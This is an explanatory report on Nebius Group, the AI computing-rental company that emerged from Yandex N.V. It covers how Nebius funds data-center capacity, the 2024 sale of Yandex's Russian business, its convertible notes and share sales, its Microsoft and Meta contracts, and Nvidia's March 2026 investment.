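# Nebius Group and Nvidia's $2 billion investment of March 2026

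## What Nebius sells and how it pays for computing capacity

Nebius Group is an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. It is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex, after the parent sold its Russian business in 2024. On 11 March 2026, Nebius's main chip supplier, Nvidia, agreed to pay it $2 billion for a pre-funded warrant, Bajwa and Sterling reported for Reuters that day. The warrant lets Nvidia collect about 8.3% of Nebius's shares later for almost no further payment.

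A company like Nebius pays for its equipment long before customers pay to use it. Nvidia's $2 billion investment was nearly four times Nebius's 2025 revenue, and Nebius borrowed another $4.3 billion in the same quarter.

### What a neocloud rents out

People in the industry call Nebius a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out computing capacity for AI. According to Bajwa and Sterling, neoclouds mostly serve technology customers and tailor their capacity to AI. A general-purpose cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, by contrast, sells storage, databases and web hosting to all kinds of firms. The American company CoreWeave is a close rival of Nebius.

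Nebius rents out time on GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. It buys the chips from Nvidia, installs them in data centers and charges other companies to use them, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%. Most of the cash came from customers paying*. That business brought in $575 million of the group's $582 million of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The rest came from smaller ventures, including Avride, a self-driving vehicle company.

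Customers buy this capacity in very different amounts. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, described the range in an interview written up for a Chinese financial site (张, *AI云新贵”Nebius CEO：“四层架构”对抗巨头，“只有不断移动才能生存*). The largest buyers are hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft and Meta. They lease whole clusters, each a large number of GPUs wired together to work on one job. Their contracts measure capacity in megawatts of electricity because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. These customers bring their own software, and Chernin conceded that a supplier can add little of value beyond the hardware. He estimated that there are perhaps a few dozen such buyers in the world.

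Nebius rents clusters by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour, to research teams that don't want to maintain the hardware themselves. The chips, storage and network are already set up when the teams log in. Chernin estimated that this service has hundreds to thousands of possible customers.

Other companies build products on AI models but do not want to manage chips. Nebius runs the models for them through a service called Token Factory and charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The service offers about 60 open models, which anyone can run and adapt. Chernin said that technical shortcuts, such as training a smaller model to copy a larger one, can cut the cost of running a model by up to 70%. The payments company Revolut, for example, once spent 99% of its budget for running models on closed ones from suppliers such as OpenAI, but began moving to open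 ones as its usage and bills grew.

Chernin argues that as Nebius takes on more of the customer's work, it becomes harder to replace and its pool of customers grows. There is some sign of this in Nebius' *Letter to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026), which reports that work running on Token Factory more than tripled in the second quarter of 2026. But large contracts still matter a great deal. Nebius signed four agreements that quarter averaging more than $1 billion each, and The Next Web named the small number of buyers as the main risk to demand for its services.

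Nebius charges lower rates to customers who commit for longer. Its founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told analysts in August 2026 that medium-term leases brought in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt per year. Leases of up to six months brought in $40 million to $50 million per megawatt on an annualized basis. Nebius presumably accepts the discount of about half because it can plan around long contracts and borrow against them.

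### From a power agreement to revenue

Nebius's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, goes mostly to chips, buildings and power equipment. In 2025 it was $4.07 billion, almost eight times the company's revenue of $529.8 million. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company expected capital expenditure of about $27 billion for that year. Hyperscalers also have to build before they earn, but they can draw on large established businesses. Nebius has no such business, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it funds most of its infrastructure with loans and share sales because it lacks the cash to buy hardware upfront.

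The order of the payments is easiest to see by following one block of capacity, say 50 megawatts.

It begins with an agreement for electricity, usually together with land or a building. The 50 megawatts then count as contracted power, which is capacity the company has secured by agreement, even if nothing has been built on the site. In May 2026, for example, Nebius (2026) announced that it had secured land and up to 1,200 megawatts in Pennsylvania for a data center it had yet to build. When the interviewer said that authorities turn down about 40% of data center applications across the industry, Chernin answered that Nebius holds more sites than it needs, so that one late project does not leave a customer with nothing.

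The next step is construction, including electrical equipment and cooling. Nebius can also lease a finished building, so that the landlord pays for construction while Nebius pays rent and buys the chips. Once the site is complete and has its electricity supply, the block becomes connected power. Nebius' *NBIS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) uses the term for capacity that is "either active or ready for GPU deployment", so a connected site may not have any GPUs yet.

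The chips are then installed. Andrey Korolenko, who runs product and infrastructure at Nebius, told analysts in August 2026 that the remaining work is to commission the data center, build the network and the clusters, install the software platform, and bring the customers on. "Then the revenue generation starts," Korolenko said. The work takes a few months, according to The Next Web. Only when it is finished does the block count as active power, meaning capacity that runs installed chips and can earn revenue. At Volozh's medium-term prices, 50 active megawatts would bring in $1 billion to $1.25 billion a year.

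In the first quarter of 2026, Nebius made an operating loss of $128 million on revenue of $399 million. Depreciation and a small related charge came to 53% of that revenue. Depreciation spreads the cost of the chips and buildings over the years the company uses them.

The three measures of power can differ widely at any one time. In August 2026 Nebius expected to end the year with 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) of contracted power but only 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of connected power, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. At most a fifth of the contracted power would be ready for chips by then, and the company expected almost all of the contracted total to come online over the following three to three and a half years.

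The long wait also limits what new money can do. Chernin said that funding cannot solve a capacity shortage within six months, because the company can only deliver what it already has, but that it opens up many possibilities over 24 months. Nvidia's $2 billion in March 2026 was therefore mostly a payment towards capacity for 2027 and later. If a site runs late, the money stays tied up and the revenue comes later. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that data center delays hit the company in the autumn, even as its third-quarter revenue rose 571% from a year earlier.

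### Annualized run-rate revenue

Nebius is growing fast, and its revenue jumps when large blocks of new capacity come into use, so last year's revenue is a poor guide to its present size. The company therefore also publishes annualized run-rate revenue (ARR), which is revenue from the last month of a quarter multiplied by 12 (Nebius, 2025). ARR is the company's own measure, not an accounting one.

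ARR can be much higher than a year's revenue when a company adds capacity late in the year. For example, a hypothetical company starts the year with no capacity in service. On 1 September it switches on 10 megawatts, which earn $2 million each per month, and on 1 December it adds another 40 at the same rate. It earns $20 million in each of September, October and November, and $100 million in December, for a total of $160 million for the year. Its ARR at the end of December is 12 times that month's revenue, or $1.2 billion, which is 7.5 times its revenue for the year.

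The gap between Nebius's ARR and its revenue is smaller but still wide. Saifutdinova reported that ARR passed $1 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue for that year was $529.8 million. By the end of June 2026, Nebius put ARR at $3 billion, while its revenue over the preceding four quarters totaled about $1.36 billion.

ARR is a fair description of a business whose customers have signed multi-year contracts, but it makes a business with many short leases look stronger than it is. For example, leasing ten megawatts for three months at a yearly rate of $48 million per megawatt would add $480 million to ARR, but the lease would bring in only $120 million, and the next tenant might pay half the price. ARR also excludes costs.

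### Where the money comes from

The main ways Nebius can raise cash before a site earns anything are selling shares, issuing convertible notes, collecting prepayments from customers, and borrowing against its chips and contracts. Its cash-flow statements for 2025 and for the quarter of the Nvidia deal show the amounts.

| Source of cash | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and pre-funded warrants | $1.15 billion | $2.00 billion |
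| Convertible notes | $4.16 billion | $4.34 billion |
| Customer prepayments (increase in deferred revenue) | $1.57 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Loans secured on chips | none | none |

All of the $2 billion in the top row came from Nvidia. It was the smallest of the three sums Nebius raised that quarter.

Nebius never has to repay money it raises by selling shares. The new shareholders take the risk that the data centers earn too little, and if the company fails, they are entitled only to what is left after all lenders have been repaid. Each new share also reduces the percentage of the company that existing shareholders own.

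A convertible note is a loan that the lender may turn into shares at a set price. Suppose someone lends $100 with the right to take one share instead. If the share is worth $150 when the loan falls due, the lender takes the share, and the other shareholders bear the cost. If it is worth $60, the lender asks for the $100 back. The lender's risk is that Nebius cannot pay. Nebius has to find the cash when its shares have done badly, which is also when new investors are hard to attract.

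A customer who prepays gives Nebius cash before it delivers the service, and Nebius uses the cash to buy equipment. The customer risks getting the capacity late or, if Nebius fails, not at all. Because Nebius owes the service, its accounts show the money as a liability called deferred revenue. That liability grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2025 to almost $6 billion by the middle of 2026. The Next Web pointed out that such deposits are cheaper than debt and are evidence that buyers will pay years ahead, but are "not the same thing as earning money".

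Nebius describes its building program as paying for itself, though its cash flow from operations includes customers' prepayments. In February 2026, management expected cash flows to fund roughly 60% or more of that year's capital expenditure, according to MarketBeat. In the first quarter of 2026, cash flow from operations was $2.26 billion, while deferred revenue rose by $3.2 billion. Some of that increase may have been invoices that customers had not yet paid, since unpaid bills rose by $759 million. Even if all of those bills were for prepayments, operations would have used about $180 million in cash without the customers' advances.

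The remaining source is a loan secured on particular assets, such as a batch of GPUs or the payments due under a customer's contract. If Nebius stops paying, the lender can take the assets. The lender's main worry is how much they would then be worth, since used chips lose value as newer models come out and a contract's value depends on the customer's ability to pay. Other creditors are also worse off because they can no longer claim the best assets. Nebius raised its first loan against its own GPUs, worth $775 million, in July 2026. When Nvidia invested in March, the company was still relying on shareholders, noteholders and customers for funding.

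## The sale of Yandex's Russian business, 2022 to 2024

Nebius paid for its first large chip orders with money from the sale of Yandex's Russian business. The sale brought in about $2.6 billion in cash and 162 million of the company's own shares. The company kept a data center in Finland, about 1,300 employees and several small businesses.

### A Dutch parent with its business in Russia

Yandex began as a search engine in 1997 and grew into Russia's largest internet group, with businesses in search, advertising and ride-hailing. People often called it "Russia's Google", according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2024). From 2007 its parent was a Dutch company, Yandex N.V., whose Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq in May 2011 and on the Moscow Exchange in 2014. The Dutch company also has Class B shares, which carry more votes.

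Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024), which the parent company sent to investors before they voted on the sale, describes a group of more than 200 subsidiaries. Nearly 80 of them were Russian companies, and managers ran the main ones from Moscow. The businesses the parent later sold produced more than 95% of the group's revenue in the first nine months of 2023.

Foreign investors therefore owned the Russian business only through shares in a Dutch company. This structure allowed the Dutch parent to gather the Russian subsidiaries under a new holding company and sell it, while keeping its own legal identity, its Nasdaq listing and everything outside Russia.

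The same structure had worried the Russian government for years because it left foreigners in control of a company that held Russians' personal data. In 2019 shareholders tried to ease that concern by giving a special "priority share" to a foundation. The foundation could nominate two directors and veto a sale of the main businesses, so it too had to approve the split.

### The trading halt and the sanctions on Volozh

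On 28 February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex N.V. and other companies with large Russian operations. The shares kept trading in Moscow, but Russia did not let investors from "unfriendly" countries, its term for those that had imposed sanctions, trade there. The United States, Britain, the European Union (EU) and Switzerland never sanctioned the company itself, but its auditor resigned over compliance concerns, and some law firms and consultants refused to work for it.

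The EU sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's founder, in June 2022, and he resigned from every post at the company. The EU described him as a leading businessperson in sectors that provided the Russian government with substantial revenue. It also cited the Russian state banks among Yandex's shareholders, Russia's veto over sales of important technology, and allegations that the search engine promoted state narratives. The United States and Britain did not sanction him, and the economist Anders Åslund called the EU's reasons "poor and dubious". Yandex sold its news service to the Russian internet company VK in September 2022.

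In August 2023 Volozh publicly condemned the invasion as "barbaric". He later said he had stayed silent for 18 months because he first needed to move about 1,000 employees who wanted to leave Russia. The EU lifted its sanctions on him in March 2024, four months before the sale closed. He probably could not have run an Amsterdam company if they had stayed in place.

In March 2023, Nasdaq's staff decided to delist Yandex N.V.'s shares. The company appealed, and in June a Nasdaq panel overturned the decision on several conditions, including that the company complete the sale of its Russian business.

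### Why the board sold everything in Russia

The board had set up a committee in July 2022 to review the company's options. The committee considered moving the parent company to Russia, merging with a Russian partner, handing control to local managers, and selling or spinning off only the international businesses. It also considered selling a controlling stake in the Russian business and keeping the rest, and in late 2022 the company's advisers began looking for a buyer for that stake. During 2023 the board settled on a complete sale, partly because it believed any remaining tie to Russia would hold back the international businesses.

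Waiting to sell also carried the risk of losing control of the business. In June 2023 the Danish brewer Carlsberg agreed to sell its Russian subsidiary. The following month the Russian state took over the subsidiary's management, and the sale stalled. The French food company Danone also lost control of its Russian business while looking for a buyer. In August 2023 Russia passed a law under which foreign parent companies could lose control of companies it considered economically significant.

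The international businesses also needed money. Profits from Russia had always paid for them, but Russia now restricted payments to parent companies in "unfriendly" countries. If the board rejected a bad price, the company might get nothing, and Yandex N.V. warned shareholders that a failed sale would cast significant doubt on whether the remaining businesses could keep going.

### How Russia's rules set the price

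An owner from an "unfriendly" country needed approval from a Russian government commission to sell a Russian business. The commission required an independent appraisal and a price at least 50% below the appraised value. On 4 February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell for 475 billion rubles, then about $5.2 billion, which was about half the official appraisal.

At its Moscow share price over the three months to the end of January 2024, the whole of Yandex N.V., including the international businesses, was worth about 918 billion rubles, or $10.2 billion. The sale price was just over half of that. The Moscow price was probably already low, because most foreign investors could not trade there. The company had been worth about $30 billion in November 2021.

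The price was also low for the size of the business, at less than seven months of its 2023 revenue of $9.3 billion. The board could not get an international bank to give an opinion on whether the price was fair, but told shareholders that this was the highest price it could get.

The buyer was a new Russian investment fund called Consortium.First, in which no investor had a controlling stake.

| Investor in the fund | Share |
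|---|---|
| Senior managers of the Russian business | 35% |
| Alexander Chachava, a venture capital investor | 25% |
| A fund owned by the oil company Lukoil | 15% |
| Pavel Prass, an investment manager | 15% |
| Alexander Ryazanov, a businessman formerly in oil and gas | 10% |

Yandex N.V. hired investigators to check that none of the buyers was under Western blocking sanctions. It expected the buyers to borrow much of the cash in Russia. Shareholders approved the deal on 7 March 2024 at two meetings, one for holders of Class A shares and one for all shareholders, as Interfax's *Yandex N.V. shareholders approve sale of Russian business to group of investors* reported. Yandex (2024) announced the same day that the government commission had approved the deal. The sale also needed Vladimir Putin's consent because the buying group included a bank, and he had already given it.

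### Payment in yuan and in the company's own shares

Under Russia's usual terms, a foreign seller's money went to a blocked account in Russia, stayed in the country in rubles, or was paid after a delay. Those terms would have made the cash nearly useless to Nebius. Yandex N.V. instead arranged for the buyers to pay in Chinese yuan outside Russia.

The buyers paid the rest in Yandex N.V.'s own Class A shares. Nearly a million investors held such shares through Russia's system for recording share ownership and were cut off from Nasdaq. The buyers could acquire these shares for cash or in exchange for shares in the new Russian holding company. They then handed them back to Yandex N.V. This reduced the amount of foreign currency the buyers needed and let Russian investors swap their shares for a stake in the Russian business.

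The sale closed in two stages. Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual report it filed with the American securities regulator, gives the amounts.

| | Stake sold | Cash | Class A shares received | Value of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | 68% | $2,458 million | 67.6 million | $931 million |
| 12 July 2024 | 28% | $184 million | 94.9 million | $1,355 million |
| Total | 96% | $2,642 million | 162.5 million | $2,286 million |

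The cash and shares together came to $4.93 billion. In February, Yandex N.V. had announced a price of $5.2 billion, which was the agreed ruble price converted at that day's exchange rate. In July the company gave the figure as $5.4 billion, presumably because the exchange rate had moved.

There are also two figures for the cash. Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* gives $2.8 billion. The difference is probably the missing 4% of the Russian business. Shortly before the first closing, Yandex N.V. sold that stake for $208 million to a subsidiary that was itself part of the sale, to supply shares for the Russian employees' incentive plan.

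Nebius recorded a loss of $785 million on the sale, even though the price was well above the $2.95 billion book value of the Russian business's net assets at the end of 2023. The loss was mainly due to the ruble's fall, which over the years had reduced the dollar value of the Russian assets by billions. The company had kept those currency losses out of its reported profit, but when it sold the business and changed its reporting currency to dollars, it had to include $2.43 billion of them in its 2024 earnings.

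### How the returned shares became treasury stock

A company that gets its own shares back can cancel them or keep them as treasury stock. Treasury shares no longer count as outstanding, so no one else has a claim on the company through them, but the company can sell them later or give them to employees.

Nebius kept the 162.5 million shares for employee awards and future fundraising, and also to reduce tax. Dutch law treats the return of the shares as a buyback, which is normally subject to a 15% withholding tax. The company expected to avoid most or all of this tax by holding the shares as a temporary investment for later use, though it warned that the Dutch authorities might disagree.

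Shares outstanding across both classes fell by 45%, from about 361 million to 199 million. Someone who had owned 1% of Yandex N.V. and kept their shares now owned about 1.8% of a much smaller company.

In February 2024 the board planned to return a substantial part of the net proceeds from the sale to the remaining shareholders, probably by buying back their shares. Nebius bought back no shares for cash that year. It spent $808 million on equipment, mostly chips and data center hardware, and used another $308 million in its day-to-day operations.

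Nebius had $2.45 billion in cash at the end of 2024. About $670 million of that, after costs, came from selling shares in December. Without the share sale, it would have had roughly $1.8 billion.

### What stayed with the company

The main physical asset was the data center in Mäntsälä, Finland, a site that Yandex had secured in 2015 and Nebius later expanded. In December 2023 it held 2,800 GPUs and had room for 15,000. It also housed a supercomputer that ranked 16th in the world, and waste heat from the data center warmed local homes.

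About 1,300 people stayed with the company. More than 1,000 of them had worked for Yandex, and many had moved out of Russia since February 2022. The cloud business employed over 400 specialists in hardware, cloud software and AI. Moving people to more expensive countries helped raise product development spending from $58 million in 2022 to $112 million in 2023, when the remaining businesses had combined revenue of $21 million.

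The buyers of the Russian business got the technology it had developed, and Nebius had only temporary licenses to it during 2024. So Nebius's engineers rebuilt its cloud platform from scratch and launched the new version in October 2024. Nebius also agreed not to hire from the Russian business for five years, with some exceptions.

Besides its cloud business, the company kept three businesses that had developed inside Yandex. Avride's engineers had worked on self-driving technology for more than eight years, and their cars and delivery robots had covered 20 million kilometers on public roads. Toloka had used a large pool of online workers for over a decade to supply labeled data for machine learning, and was now selling data to developers of AI models. TripleTen taught programming and other technical skills to people changing careers, mainly in the Americas.

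| Business | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius (cloud) | $9.6 million | $68.3 million |
| TripleTen | $8.2 million | $28.8 million |
| Toloka | $11.1 million | $26.4 million |
| Avride | none | $0.3 million |
| Group, after removing sales between the businesses | $20.9 million | $117.5 million |

The company also kept 28% of ClickHouse, which makes database software for analyzing large amounts of data quickly. ClickHouse began as an internal Yandex project and became a separate company with outside investors in September 2021. In its accounts for the end of 2024, Nebius valued all its holdings of this kind at $91 million, far less than the ClickHouse stake alone would be worth by 2026.

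### Why management chose AI computing

When shareholders voted on the sale, management had already made the cloud business its priority, although it was not the largest of the four by revenue. The cloud business had installed its first GPUs and begun selling access to them in late 2023. In the circular, Yandex N.V. pointed to a shortage of computing power for AI. It expected to sell to small and medium-sized AI companies in Europe, the United States and the Middle East.

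The sale agreement also barred Nebius from competing with Yandex's main Russian businesses anywhere in the world for five years, which ruled out a new search engine or ride-hailing service. Nebius could keep developing its existing international businesses, though not in Russia or Belarus.

Of those, the cloud business best fit what the company had left. The engineers knew how to design servers and run large data centers, and the Finnish site had room for about five times as many GPUs as it held. Nebius also had far more cash than a coding school or a data-labeling service could readily use. Avride needed a lot of capital too, but it had almost no revenue, and Nebius was looking for outside investors to help fund it.

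Nebius could spend the money quickly on GPUs to rent out and start earning from them within months. Its capital expenditure rose almost tenfold in 2024, and 73% of it went to a single supplier, which Nebius did not name. Morgan Lewis' *YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses* (2024), a statement from the company's lawyers, called the sale the largest Western exit from Russia to date. It said the company now aimed to become a leading European supplier of infrastructure to AI developers.

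The plan was risky because Nebius had just sold the operations that had always covered its expenses. Even before the sale, the board expected the international businesses to need new investors in the near to medium term.

### The return to Nasdaq

Yandex N.V. became Nebius Group N.V. in August 2024. Its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq on 21 October under the symbol NBIS, almost 32 months after the halt. The company then had a great deal of cash, an experienced team and very little revenue.

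In its accounts for the sale, Nebius valued the shares it received in July 2024 at about $14.30 each. At that value, all 199 million outstanding shares were worth $2.84 billion, roughly the amount of cash the sale had brought in. This implied that the data center, the engineers, the four businesses and the ClickHouse stake were together worth almost nothing. But Nasdaq trading was still suspended, so $14.30 was an accounting value rather than a price set by American investors.

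Investors valued Nebius more highly once trading resumed. Six weeks later, on 2 December, a group of them agreed to buy 33.3 million shares from the company at $21.00 each. At that price, the 235.8 million shares outstanding at the end of the year were worth $4.95 billion. Excluding its $2.45 billion in cash, the company was valued at about $2.5 billion, or 21 times its 2024 revenue.

That is a high price for a group that made an operating loss of $441 million that year. But Nebius reported fourth-quarter revenue of $37.9 million, more than five times the figure a year earlier. Investors were also betting on what the company could build with its cash, which made up about half of its valuation.

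The shares Nebius sold in December were treasury shares it had accepted from the Russian buyers at an average value of about $14 each. It sold them for $21 each, a total difference of roughly $230 million. At the end of the year it still held 126 million treasury shares, which would have raised another $2.65 billion at the December price.

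## The fundraising and customer contracts of December 2024 to February 2026

Between December 2024 and September 2025, Nebius raised about $6 billion from investors, more than twice the cash it had received for Yandex's Russian business. In the autumn of 2025 it signed contracts with Microsoft and Meta together worth about $20 billion. In February 2026 it planned to spend $16 billion to $20 billion within the year but had identified sources for only about 60% of the money.

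| Date | What Nebius sold | Amount | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Class A shares | $700 million | $21.00 |
| June 2025 | Convertible notes | $1.0 billion | $51.45 on conversion |
| September 2025 | Class A shares | $1.15 billion | $92.50 |
| September 2025 | Convertible notes | $3.16 billion | $138.75 on conversion |

### The share sale of December 2024

The first of these deals was a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors rather than to the public. Nebius named three of the buyers: Nvidia, the venture capital firm Accel, and accounts managed by the investment firm Orbis. The investors paid $21.00 a share, about 3% above the average price since the shares had resumed trading on Nasdaq six weeks earlier. Nebius planned to spend the money on GPU clusters and on more capacity in the United States and elsewhere.

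On the same day, the board decided not to buy back shares. In August 2024 shareholders had authorized it to buy up to 81 million Class A shares for no more than $10.50 each, the company's cash per share after the Russian sale. A full buyback at that price would have cost about $850 million, more than the placement raised. By December, few shareholders would have accepted the offer, because they could sell on Nasdaq for about twice that price.

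The company also narrowed its forecast for the following year. It now expected ARR, its measure of annualized recent revenue, to reach between $750 million and $1 billion by the end of 2025.

### Nvidia's first stake

Nvidia supplied 3.6% of the money in the placement and got about 0.5% of Nebius. NVIDIA's *Form 13F* (2025), a list of shareholdings that large investors file with the American securities regulator, shows that the company held 1,190,476 Nebius shares at the end of 2024. At $21.00 each, those shares cost $24,999,996. Nvidia had evidently decided to invest $25 million and bought as many whole shares as that would cover.

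Nvidia still held the same number of shares at the end of 2025, according to 13Foresight, a site that tracks these filings. They were then worth $99.6 million, about four times what Nvidia had paid. Its March 2026 investment was 80 times the size of its first.

Nvidia received shares in the December 2024 round but no seat on Nebius' board. The seat went to Matt Weigand, a partner at Accel. Nebius first let him attend board meetings as an observer and promised to nominate him as a director. Shareholders elected him in August 2025 by about 414 million votes to 0.5 million, and Nebius' *Board of Directors* page lists him as an independent non-executive director. In a March 2026 passage about Nvidia's earlier involvement, the Dutch technology news site Techzine wrote that the deal "gave Nebius a seat on the board". Readers could easily take this to mean that Nvidia had a director at Nebius, or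 that Nebius had one at Nvidia.

### The convertible notes of June 2025

Six months later Nebius borrowed $1 billion by selling convertible notes to large professional investors. Nebius (2025) said it would use the money to buy computing power and expand its data centers. Half of the notes pay 2% interest a year and fall due in June 2029, and the rest pay 3% and fall due in June 2031.

An investor who lends Nebius $1,000 through the 2029 notes receives $20 a year in interest. In June 2029 the investor can ask for the money back or convert the note into 19.4363 Class A shares, at a conversion price of $51.45 each. Nebius's shares had last traded at $36.75, so the price had to rise by 40% before the shares were worth as much as the loan.

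If the investor does not convert these notes, Nebius must repay $1,200 for every $1,000 it borrowed. This raises the share price above which the investor gains from converting to $61.74, the price at which the 19.4363 shares are worth $1,200.

| Share price in June 2029 | Value of the shares | Cash repayment | Better for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | $777 | $1,200 | Cash |
| $55.00 | $1,069 | $1,200 | Cash |
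| $61.74 | $1,200 | $1,200 | No difference |
| $100.00 | $1,944 | $1,200 | Shares |

A share price of $55 is above the conversion price, but the investor still takes the cash. At $100 the investor converts, and Nebius can deliver the shares, pay their value in cash, or do some of each.

The 2% interest rate therefore doesn't reflect the full cost of the loan. If the shares do badly and Nebius has to repay $1,200, the interest and the extra $200 add up to about 6.5% a year. If the shares do well, Nebius doesn't repay the loan in cash, but other shareholders give up part of their gains to the noteholders.

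To raise the same $1 billion by selling shares at $36.75, Nebius would have had to sell about 27 million of them. The two sets of notes convert into at most about 19 million shares under their ordinary terms. Existing shareholders therefore kept more of the company, but Nebius took on a debt that could grow to $1.225 billion by maturity.

Investors can usually convert only in the last two months of the loan, but they can convert earlier if, for example, the share price stays at least 30% above the adjusted conversion price for a set period. Under a similar price condition, Nebius can announce that it will repay the 2029 notes early, from December 2026. Investors would then convert, because the shares they received would be worth more than the repayment.

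In 2026 Nebius gave a small group of noteholders about 15.8 million shares in exchange for $800 million of the June 2025 notes, according to W.Media's *Nebius officially closes US$ 5.75 billion convertible note offering*. Ordinary conversion would have given them about 15.5 million shares, so they received slightly more for converting early. Nebius no longer had to repay the $980 million it would have owed on those notes when they matured.

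### The Microsoft contract

On 8 September 2025, a subsidiary of Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity for five years from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025) of that date, a notice to the American securities regulator, puts the value of the capacity already ordered at about $17.4 billion through 2031. Microsoft can order more, which would bring the total to about $19.4 billion. News reports use both figures.

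The $17.4 billion contract averages almost $3.5 billion a year over five years, more than six times Nebius's 2025 revenue. It was the first of the large long-term contracts with technology companies and AI laboratories that Nebius had told investors it expected.

The revenue depends on Nebius delivering the capacity in several blocks during 2025 and 2026, each with its own delivery date. If Nebius misses a date, Microsoft has to allow a grace period, after which Nebius can offer Microsoft capacity elsewhere. If it has none, Microsoft may cancel that block. Nebius also owes damages for late delivery.

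One missed date therefore does not let Microsoft cancel the whole contract. Either company can end the agreement if the other seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach within 60 days, or if the other closes down or enters certain insolvency proceedings. However, Microsoft could not end the contract solely because the Nebius subsidiary was reorganizing under Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. In that case, the subsidiary might transfer the contract to a solvent company.

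That exception matters to lenders because a contract is most useful as security when the borrower is in trouble. It would be worth little if the customer could cancel it then.

Under another clause, the two companies' obligations would begin only once Nebius confirmed to Microsoft that it had secured any additional financing it needed for the equipment. Nebius could not yet afford to build the capacity it had agreed to supply.

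### How the contract helped Nebius raise $4.3 billion

On 10 September, two days after signing, Nebius set the terms of a public share sale and a new issue of convertible notes. It had planned to sell $2 billion of notes but raised the amount to $2.75 billion (Nebius, 2025). The banks and the notes' initial buyers fully exercised their options to buy more shares and notes. The two sales raised about $4.3 billion before fees, according to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025) of 22 September.

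The money was for more than the Microsoft project. Nebius said it would spend it on computing hardware, land in good locations and more data centers.

A company can use a signed contract to raise money, most directly as security for a loan. When Nebius announced the Microsoft deal, it expected to borrow this way "in the near term". It also expected better terms because the contract payments would come from Microsoft, which is far less likely to default than Nebius.

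But the September notes were unsecured, so their buyers had no special claim on Microsoft's payments. The contract helped by making investors more confident in Nebius as a whole. It was evidence that a very large customer would commit to a young supplier for five years, and it gave investors a rough idea of future revenue, provided that Nebius built the capacity on time. The news sent the shares up sharply, and S&P Global (2025) recorded a new high of $106.60 on 23 September, two weeks after the announcement.

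The higher share price let Nebius raise more money by selling fewer shares. In September 2025 it sold 12.4 million shares for $1.15 billion, compared with 33.3 million shares for $700 million in the December 2024 placement.

Borrowing also became cheaper. The last column of the table below combines the interest with the extra amount Nebius must repay if investors do not convert, but excludes the banks' fees.

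| Notes | Interest | Repayment per $1,000 | Conversion price | Cost per year if repaid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, due 2029 | 2.00% | $1,200 | $51.45 | About 6.5% |
| June 2025, due 2031 | 3.00% | $1,250 | $51.45 | About 6.5% |
| September 2025, due 2030 | 1.00% | $1,150 | $138.75 | About 3.8% |
| September 2025, due 2032 | 2.75% | $1,150 | $138.75 | About 4.6% |

Nebius borrowed more than three times as much in September as in June, at a lower cost. It also set the conversion price 50% above the share price at the time, compared with 40% in June. The contract was probably not the only reason for the better terms. When investors expect large swings in a share's price, the right to convert is worth more to them, and they accept less interest in return. Still, Nebius probably could not have raised this much on these terms with only the revenue it had that summer.

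By the end of September 2025, Nebius had borrowed $4.16 billion through convertible notes, with interest of only about $84 million a year. But if the share price fell and no noteholders converted, Nebius would have to repay about $4.86 billion between 2029 and 2032. If all of them converted, it would issue about 42 million shares, equal to 17% of those outstanding at the end of 2025.

Nebius had not pledged the Microsoft contract as collateral, so it could still borrow against the contract later. That was useful for the company but a risk for the noteholders, who would rank behind any such lender in claims on Microsoft's payments.

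### The Meta contract

In November 2025 Nebius signed a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion, or roughly $600 million a year. Nebius's announcement (2025) gave the contract's value and length but no termination terms. The contract was less than a fifth the size of the Microsoft contract because Nebius had no more capacity to sell, according to its letter to shareholders quoted by TechInformed. Nebius planned to install the capacity Meta needed within three months.

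Nebius roughly kept to that schedule. In February 2026 the chief financial officer, Dado Alonso, told analysts that the company had delivered all of Meta's capacity by the start of the month, according to Moomoo's transcript, *Nebius Q4 2025 earnings conference call*. It had also delivered the first block to Microsoft on time. Most of Microsoft's remaining capacity was due in the second half of 2026, and Alonso did not expect a full year's revenue at the contract's final rate until 2027.

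Investors were less impressed by the Meta deal than by Microsoft's. Nebius shares fell more than 3% in early trading on the day it was announced, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nebius signs $3 billion deal with Meta* (2025). Nebius had published its third-quarter results the same morning. Revenue had more than quadrupled to $146.1 million, but the company lost $119.6 million and spent $955.5 million on property and equipment.

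Nebius also announced an at-the-market program, which would let it gradually sell up to 25 million new Class A shares on the exchange at the market price. At the share price at the end of 2025, selling all of them would have raised about $2.1 billion, roughly what Nvidia invested in March 2026. Nebius had not sold any shares through the program by February 2026. Its chief operating officer, Ophir Nave, said there were no concrete plans to use it soon.

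In the last quarter of 2025 the group raised another $100 million through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). A SAFE investor pays now for shares the company issues later, usually at a price that depends on a future funding round.

### The results for 2025

Nebius reported revenue of $529.8 million for 2025, almost six times the 2024 figure for the same businesses. Of that, $227.7 million, or 43%, came in the fourth quarter.

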